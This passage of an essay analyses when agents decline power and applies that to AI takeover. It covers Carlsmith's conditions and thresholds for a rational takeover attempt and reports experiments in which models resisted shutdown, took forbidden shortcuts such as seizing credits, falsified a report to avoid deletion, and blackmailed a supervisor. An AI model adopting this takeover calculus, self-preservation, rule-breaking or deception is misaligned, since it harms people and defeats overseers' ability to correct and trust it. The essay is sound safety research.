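The document gives the young man more power over the land and takes it from the older man, so whether power is lost overall depends on which man's power we count. Ulysses's self-binding is tactical, because the ropes take power from him only while he is listening, and he can use the power they save for the rest of his life.

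### Agents that need no ropes

Some agents might get the benefits of commitment without giving up any options. The main example in *Assure and Threaten* (Gauthier 1994) is a pair of farmers whose crops ripen a week apart. If each farmer gains 5 from help with the harvest and loses 2 by giving it, each gains 3 overall when they help each other. But the farmer whose crops ripen first is about to sell up and retire to Florida. Once he has received help, he would do better to keep his 5 and leave than to help in return. His neighbour can see this, so she won't help him, and both gain nothing.

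Lying won't work, because Gauthier assumes the farmer is a poor deceiver and his neighbour is a good judge of sincerity. So the farmer needs to assure her sincerely that he will return the help. He can't do that if he knows he will choose whatever is best for him when the time comes.

Gauthier concludes that the farmer has misunderstood what rationality requires. The farmer should judge a way of making decisions by all its effects, including what it makes possible beforehand. He gets 3 if he is someone who returns help and nothing if he is someone who reconsiders, so it is rational for him to return the help, even though leaving would by then be better for him.

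The farmer should keep his commitment only if doing so leaves him better off than if he had never made it. If a storm raised the burden of returning the help from 2 to 6, he would lose 1 overall and could rationally refuse. A farmer who had handed over a deposit as security would lose it if he refused, even after a storm.

Gauthier had earlier called this kind of agent a *constrained maximizer*. McClennen (2009), in *Constrained Maximization and Resolute Choice*, describes such an agent as disposed, under certain conditions, to follow a fair cooperative scheme instead of maximizing its own utility. McClennen's own *resolute chooser* adopts a plan that serves its concerns well and sticks to it, even when it would later prefer to do something else.

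*Functional decision theory*, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares set out in 2017, leads to similar behaviour in a different way. An agent that follows it asks which output of its decision procedure would have the best results, given that other people may be predicting that output. If the neighbour helps only when she correctly predicts that the farmer will return the help, he gets 3 if his procedure returns it and nothing if it doesn't. He therefore returns it, even if he never promised to. If she would have helped him whatever she predicted, the theory gives him no such reason to return the help.

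All three kinds of agent keep their options. The farmer could still drive to Florida, but his neighbour helps him because she expects that he won't. Giving up options is therefore most useful to an agent whose intentions others can't tell, or one they expect to change its mind.

Reliability benefits a farmer only if others can recognize it. If the neighbour recognizes a reliable farmer 90 per cent of the time, that farmer can expect 0.9 × 3 = 2.7. An unreliable farmer who fools her 20 per cent of the time can expect 0.2 × 5 = 1, but he would do better than the reliable farmer if he could fool her more than 54 per cent of the time.

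Whether keeping a plan is a tactical exception depends on how much of the plan we consider. In the last week alone, the farmer gives up time and gets nothing for it afterwards, but over the whole arrangement he gives up 2 to get 5.

### Whether keeping the plan is rational

Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle isolates the difficulty. A rich man will pay you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, he believes that you sincerely intend to drink a toxin tomorrow morning that would make you ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He is very good at reading intentions, and you will have the money before the time comes to drink. By then, drinking would only make you ill. If you know this tonight, it is hard to see how you could intend to drink.

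Gauthier thinks you should form the intention and then drink. He points out that it would be worth spending the night strapped to a couch, with a timer set to release the toxin into your mouth, if that would convince the rich man. Making up your mind to drink would get you the same money without the bad night. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers do not widely agree that drinking is rational, and some treat Gauthier's conclusion as a reason to reject his theory.

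Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, argues that a disposition can be worth having even though acting on it is irrational. He imagines two people on a desert island who can read each other's intentions. One tries to enslave the other by regularly threatening to set off a bomb, and the other protects himself by becoming someone who ignores threats. Then, in a momentary lapse, the first demands a coconut and threatens to blow them both up. Becoming a threat-ignorer was a sensible gamble, but it seems absurd to ignore this threat and die over a coconut.

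Gauthier at first accepted that ignoring the threat would be rational. He later held that an agent need not stick to a disposition that has turned out to make its life worse. Parfit therefore changed the example so that the disposition had once saved the man's life. In this version the disposition has done him more good than harm overall, so he should still keep the coconut and die under Gauthier's revised view.

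Gauthier could say instead that a disposition must be useful at the time of acting. That would save the man on the island, but it would also release the farmer, whose reliability stops being useful to him once his own crops are harvested. Parfit's objection is strong because it is hard to find a rule that binds the farmer without also requiring the man on the island to act in a way that gets him killed.

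Gauthier's best reply is that the usual theory is self-defeating. An agent that always chooses what is best at the time does worse by its own standards than one that keeps its plans, and he sees no reason to accept such a theory if another is available. Parfit answers that being irrational can sometimes benefit an agent, but that this doesn't make it rational. If a demon rewarded people for believing that rational acts require a pink bow tie, the belief would benefit them but still be false.

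Parfit seems right that a disposition's benefits don't by themselves make every act that follows from it rational. But he agrees with Gauthier that people should acquire such a disposition if they can and if having it would be best for them. So on either view, an agent able to change how it makes decisions might make itself reliable. Parfit and Gauthier disagree about whether the agent would be acting rationally when it later kept its word. If it could still talk itself out of the plan at that point, and others could foresee this, it would still need the couch.

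### Disliking power itself

Some agents might turn down power because they don't like having it. A woman who hates giving orders may refuse a promotion even if it comes with no extra work and nobody would resent her for it. She doesn't expect to gain more power later by refusing, so her choice is a fundamental exception to the idea that restraint is only a way to get more power.

Unlike a strategic reason, hers doesn't depend on how others will respond. Suppose someone offers the landowner all the wells in the valley, in complete secrecy and with no risk of losing them. He would accept if he had held back only for fear of his neighbours, but he would still refuse if he disliked having other people depend on him.

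Whether an agent declines power depends on exactly what it dislikes. Someone who hates scheming might refuse to plot for a throne but accept one she inherited, while someone who hates ruling would refuse it either way and might go to some trouble to give it away. A general who dislikes anyone having great power could even seize it himself to keep it from a rival.

Explaining every refusal by a dislike of power would be as empty as explaining every choice by a desire for it. Either explanation needs independent evidence. If a woman repeatedly chooses a job without subordinates over one with ten, and the pay, hours and other duties are the same, a dislike of authority is a reasonable explanation.

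Tarsney doubts that the mere possibility of such preferences would reverse the general tendency to choose power. If we know nothing about an agent, he suggests, it is as likely to be attracted to seeking power as averse to it. Suppose power is worth 2 to an agent as a means, and its attraction or aversion to power for its own sake adds between −5 and 5, with all values equally likely. The agent will then choose power 70 per cent of the time. If power is worth 4 as a means, this rises to 90 per cent.

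These figures don't apply to an agent known to dislike power, but even that agent may accept power that is useful enough. If its dislike amounts to −5, it would refuse power worth 4 as a means to its other goals but accept power worth 10. Near-absolute power could be worth that much to an agent with an important goal that it has little hope of achieving any other way.

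## What the exceptions mean for power-seeking by advanced AI

Advanced AI systems might one day be able to gain more power than any person has ever had. The argument that they would seek it, with disastrous results, has four steps:

1. Power helps with most final goals.
2. Gaining power is worth its cost in the situations AI systems will face.
3. AI systems will act on that reason.
4. They will do so to a catastrophic degree, leaving humanity permanently without power.

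Thorstad similarly distinguishes three claims. *Goal realization* is the claim that certain things, such as power, would help agents achieve a wide range of final goals. *Goal pursuit* is the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things. *Catastrophic goal pursuit* adds that they would go so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. The list above divides goal pursuit in two, since an agent may leave power alone either because the drawbacks of seeking it are too great or because the agent never acts on its reason to seek it.

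The exceptions affect different steps:

| Exception | Step it mainly affects |
|---|---|
| Goals that power doesn't help with, such as fetching milk at once | Power helps with most goals |
| Effort, delay, risk, opposition, and better deals through commitment | Power is worth its cost |
| Dislike of power, self-binding, and planning that never considers gaining power | AI systems will act on the reason |
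| Satisfied goals, and concern for what happens to people | They will do so to a catastrophic degree |

The claim that power helps with most goals is the hardest to weaken. It already allows for exceptions such as the milk, and many agents who decline power would still accept it as a gift, just as the woman in the cabin would accept more firewood. The power-seeking theorems also mainly support this claim, because they leave out most of the downsides of power.

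Thorstad thinks the catastrophic step needs much stronger assumptions about an AI's values. An AI that cares slightly too much about people drinking green tea has a goal its designers didn't want, but no reason to overthrow them. He describes two more dangerous faults. In *catastrophic underweighting*, an AI cares far too little about people losing power. In *rapid swamping*, enough progress towards some other goal outweighs its concern about people losing power. For example, an AI that counts human disempowerment as a loss of 1,000 and each new factory as a gain of 1 would accept disempowerment for 1,001 factories. If the total value it placed on factories could never exceed 500, it wouldn't accept disempowerment for any number of them.

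Thorstad doubts that training will produce such values in systems that understand people well. He asked GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked if it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research. It refused and gave moral reasons. This shows that the model could interpret a badly worded goal sensibly, but it is weak evidence about how a system would act on a goal it had learned in training. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 could presumably have explained why companies object to break-ins, but they broke in anyway.

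### When a takeover attempt would be rational

Carlsmith sets out conditions under which an AI would rationally try to take over the world:

- It can plan, its plans determine what it does, it carries them through, and it considers plans that involve taking over.
- It cares about results in the world, including results far enough in the future for a takeover to help. An AI that has to fetch coffee within five minutes gains nothing from a takeover that would last a month.
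- It prefers its best takeover plan to its best plan without a takeover.

The last condition depends on five factors: how satisfied the AI would be without taking over, how much it would value the world it then controlled, how much it dislikes what it would have to do on the way, how likely it is to succeed, and how bad failure would be. Together they set the lowest acceptable chance of success, as in any gamble for power. If failure is worth 0, as in the table, that chance is the value of carrying on divided by the value of winning, which includes anything the AI dislikes about taking over:

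| The AI | Carrying on | Winning | Lowest acceptable chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants far more than it has | 50 | 100 | 50 per cent |
| Wants far more, but dislikes taking over | 50 | 70 | 71 per cent |
| Wants far more, but strongly dislikes taking over | 50 | 40 | None is high enough |
| Has almost everything it wants | 99 | 100 | 99 per cent |
| Has almost everything, and slightly dislikes taking over | 99 | 98 | None is high enough |

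Carlsmith argues that the classic arguments for AI danger rely heavily on the assumption that some AI systems will be able to take over very easily and by many different routes. If success is almost certain, an AI can ignore the possibility of failure. If it has many routes, it can probably find one that avoids whatever it dislikes doing. For example, an AI that refuses to lie might break into data centres instead. In the table, a less objectionable route could raise the value of winning from 40 back towards 100. But having many routes doesn't help an AI that dislikes people losing control, since people lose control whichever route it takes.

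If takeover is harder than this, we need to know much more about an AI's goals to predict what it will do. The kind of takeover available to the AI may also destroy what it hoped to gain. Someone might like to rule a peaceful kingdom but not the wasteland left by a nuclear war.

### Weak, equal and dominant systems

In the first case, the AI is much weaker than its overseers and has a 1 per cent chance of taking over if it tries. Every AI in the table would hold back here. Its overseers can retrain it or shut it down, as developers did with some training runs in 2026. It might still take small steps that nobody is likely to notice. Overseers can learn little about its values from its restraint, because it would have good reason to behave whether it wanted to rule or would hate to.

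If several AI systems and human institutions were roughly equal in strength, and one AI had a 40 per cent chance of defeating the rest, that AI would still hold back, given the figures in the table. Commitments, alliances and reassurance matter most in this situation because the parties can hurt one another and have something to offer. Tarsney accepts that in a world like this, how useful power is may be a relatively poor guide to how AIs behave.

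The usual comparison is with states, which often have conflicting goals without destroying one another. Rory Svarc made this point in a criticism of *AI Survival Stories*, a paper about how humanity might survive powerful AI. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, who wrote the paper, reply that peace between states depends partly on deterrence, which requires the two sides to have somewhat comparable power. People may be unable to deter a vastly stronger AI. The three also note that the risk could last for thousands of years, and that states might well cause an extinction-level catastrophe in that time.

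Cappelen and colleagues add that AI systems may live under hostile conditions, in which people constantly replace them, take the products of their work and frustrate their goals. This would make carrying on less attractive. If carrying on were worth 20 instead of 50 to the first AI in the table, the lowest chance of success it would accept would fall from 50 to 20 per cent, and it would take the 40 per cent gamble.

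Having many powerful AI systems could be safer for people than having one. Suppose each system has an even chance of sharing human values. With a single dominant AI, humanity has a 50 per cent chance of losing everything. If many AIs bargain peacefully, the friendly half might secure about half of all resources, enough for humanity to survive. Cappelen and colleagues describe a simple model of this kind but give several reasons to doubt it. The systems might fight, hostile ones might easily destroy humanity anyway, and making a system friendly might leave it less capable than its rivals.

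Finally, suppose an AI has a 99.9 per cent chance of gaining near-absolute power if it tries. Both the AI that wants far more than it has and the one that only moderately dislikes taking over will try. Tarsney expects such an opportunity to tempt most agents that maximize expected utility, unless they can already expect something very good without it or would have to give up a great deal of what they value to seek power. He adds that even a 50 per cent chance of the first superintelligent agent seeking power should be more than enough to worry people.

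### Which reasons for restraint remain

Exceptions that depend on how others react to an agent's options weaken as others lose the ability to affect the agent's goals. Once others can't affect those goals at all, the agent can ignore their reactions, and the subset argument applies again. A commander has no reason to burn his ships if the defenders are already helpless, and a landowner doesn't need his neighbours' trust to keep his wells if they can't take them.

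Satisfied goals and dislike of power differ from the other exceptions because they affect how much the agent values the result. An AI that strongly dislikes ruling people has as much reason to refuse when those people are helpless as when they are strong. Satisfaction alone is less reliable. An AI that has almost everything it wants would still take over if it had a 99.9 per cent chance of success, because nothing outweighs the small gain. Since the gain is small, a slight dislike of taking over is enough to stop it.

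Other reasons for restraint could remain. An AI that expects its goals to change may want to limit what its later self can do, regardless of what other agents exist. An AI may also want something that people can only give freely, such as friendship, and would lose it by forcing them to obey.

An AI that is unsure of its goal has another reason to leave people in control, since they might correct its mistakes. *The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) accepts this exception but argues that an AI that considers its goal settled would see people's ability to override it as a threat. A benevolent goal might not prevent this. Suppose an AI wants to maximize the total welfare of a million people, ten of whom can override it. Ruining the lives of those ten would reduce the total by only about 0.001 per cent, so the AI might do it for a very small improvement in its chance of success. Manipulating them without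 making them unhappy would reduce the total even less.

### If the balance of power changes

An AI that holds back only because it is weak may stop holding back when it becomes strong, so this tactical exception gives little assurance about later behaviour. Clark says an AI has an *incentive* to weaken human control when the benefits of some way of doing so outweigh its drawbacks, and only a *regret* when no such way exists. A new method with smaller drawbacks can turn the regret into an incentive without any change in the AI's goals. Clark concedes that an incentive of unknown size isn't enough to predict what an AI will do.

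Temporary restraint can still be useful. Carlsmith thinks AI systems too weak to take over easily could help people with research on alignment, security and control. This research might make later systems safer, or at least make it harder for them to take over.

### If competition favours accumulation

Even if most AI systems rationally limit their power, those that don't may end up with most of the resources. Suppose one system in ten reinvests everything and grows by 20 per cent a year, while the others spend more on their final goals and grow by 10 per cent. If all start with equal resources, the fast-growing tenth will hold about 60 per cent of the total after 30 years. The others' choice can still be rational, since they may have achieved more of what they wanted. But predictions based on what most systems choose will underestimate how much power-seeking there is.

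Training could have a similar effect. A commenter on *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*, a 2025 post by Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, argues that developers will select systems that perform tasks well, and that doing long tasks well requires pursuing convergent instrumental goals. The argument is plausible for modest goals, such as keeping a program running until it finishes, but less convincing for seeking power over people, which most tasks don't require.

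Competition can also favour restraint. As long as people decide which systems to use, they may reject one that oversteps its limits, as OpenAI did when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. The growth example assumes that nobody stops the fast-growing systems. But people can judge systems only by behaviour they can observe, so this pressure may also favour systems that hide what they are doing.

### Experiments that vary the incentive

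*Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) argues that critics of instrumental convergence have not removed the safety concern but have changed what experiments need to establish. Showing that power would be useful to an AI is no longer enough, and experiments also need to test whether models pursue power and under what conditions.

Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, tested ten models on seven simulated office tasks. Each task had an official procedure and a shortcut, such as taking computing credits from another team or disabling a shutdown control. Some of the shortcuts involved gaining resources or avoiding shutdown, while others were only related forms of rule-breaking. Each model did every task three times under each of eight conditions, for 1,680 runs in all. Models used the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1 per cent. Six of the conditions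 show what made a difference:

| Condition | Runs in which models used the shortcut |
|---|---|
| Rules forbid the shortcut, official route works | 1.9 per cent |
| Same, but success is described as critical | 1.9 per cent |
| Rules are vague | 6.7 per cent |
| Rules permit the shortcut | 8.1 per cent |
| Rules permit the shortcut, but it is useless | 0.5 per cent |
| Rules forbid the shortcut, official route is blocked | 17.6 per cent |

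Models rarely used a permitted shortcut that didn't help, and they broke the rules most often when they couldn't finish the task otherwise. Both results fit the idea that models take shortcuts when they are useful. But making success more important had no effect, although it should have made the shortcut more attractive to an agent weighing benefits against drawbacks. The rules allowed the shortcut in 18 of the 86 cases, so the overall rate overstates how often models broke the rules.

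The models also differed widely. Gemini 3 Flash used the shortcut in 17.3 per cent of runs and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 16.7 per cent, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never did. When a cloud-computing budget was 500 credits short and the official route was blocked, GLM-5.1 took the credits from another team, but GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished. In a small follow-up with the two Gemini models, a reminder of the rules reduced shortcuts from 13 runs in 18 to four, and so did an official way to report the problem. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found no direct evidence that any model was planning strategically against its users.

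Mia Hopman, Jannes Elstner and colleagues (2026) looked for *scheming*, which they measured as covertly taking an action that served a goal such as self-preservation. The rate was close to zero in all four settings, except for Gemini 3 Pro, which schemed at a rate of 3 per cent in a setting where it had to report on ways to cut costs. The model identified deleting itself as the way to save the most money, then falsified data in its report.

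This rate rose to 59 per cent when the model was also given an instruction, taken from a commercial web browser's AI agent, that encouraged it to act independently. Removing the threat of deletion brought the rate back down to 3 per cent, and making the report only one influence on the decision brought it to 7 per cent. These last two changes made scheming less worthwhile, so an agent that weighed its incentives would have reacted the same way.

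Other changes don't fit this explanation. Removing one file-editing tool also reduced the rate to 7 per cent, but removing every tool raised it to 63 per cent. Telling the model that the user would check its spreadsheet later sometimes increased scheming. The model's reasoning suggested that the warning had drawn its attention to the chance to edit the spreadsheet first. The researchers concluded that associations with the prompt's wording explained the behaviour better than a coherent strategy did.

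### Experiments on shutdown and survival

In the best-known shutdown experiment, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a list of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next one would shut them down. Thorstad (2026) reports in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that the three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, avoided shutdown between 88 and 95 per cent of the time. An instruction to allow shutdown cut this to 2 per cent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that the instruction took priority over all others cut its rate to 2 per cent.

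Rajamanoharan and Nanda read Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning in the same experiment and concluded that it was trying to finish what it took to be its main task. It often treated the shutdown warning as part of a puzzle. When they made clear that allowing shutdown took priority, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o4-mini all stopped resisting.

The commenter replied that instrumental convergence predicts that models will avoid shutdown to finish a task, even if they care more about following clear instructions. One of the researchers answered that the results were evidence only about the task at hand, not about a general tendency towards self-preservation. Both points seem right. The models acted as if staying on would help them finish, but nothing suggests that they wanted to stay on for any other reason. Developers may find it hard to explicitly forbid every harmful shortcut, though, especially those they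 haven't thought of.

Unclear instructions are a less convincing explanation for another experiment, in which Claude 4 blackmailed a fictional supervisor who planned to shut it down. Most of the models Anthropic tested still used blackmail when they had no assigned goal and their replacement would have shared their aims. Anthropic suspected a mixture of causes, including a desire for self-preservation, poor reasoning and distrust of the scenario.

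*Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) placed two agents in a simulated world where both were running out of energy and could attack each other to get more. GPT-4o attacked in 83.3 per cent of trials, but only 16.7 per cent when the prompt called the situation a game. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and three smaller models never attacked, and Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy in most trials. All the rates are multiples of one sixth, so each may come from as few as six trials.

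Thorstad objects that the shutdown experiment involved no serious harm, so it can't show that models would resist shutdown when their actions threatened a catastrophe. The other experiments have the same limitation. They also put models in the position of the weak AI, with little lasting power to gain. A model that behaves well there may be obedient, satisfied or averse to power, or it may expect to fail, and these possibilities lead to different predictions about a much stronger system. Researchers could tell a model that it had a safe opportunity to take over, but a model capable of doing so might realize it was being tested.
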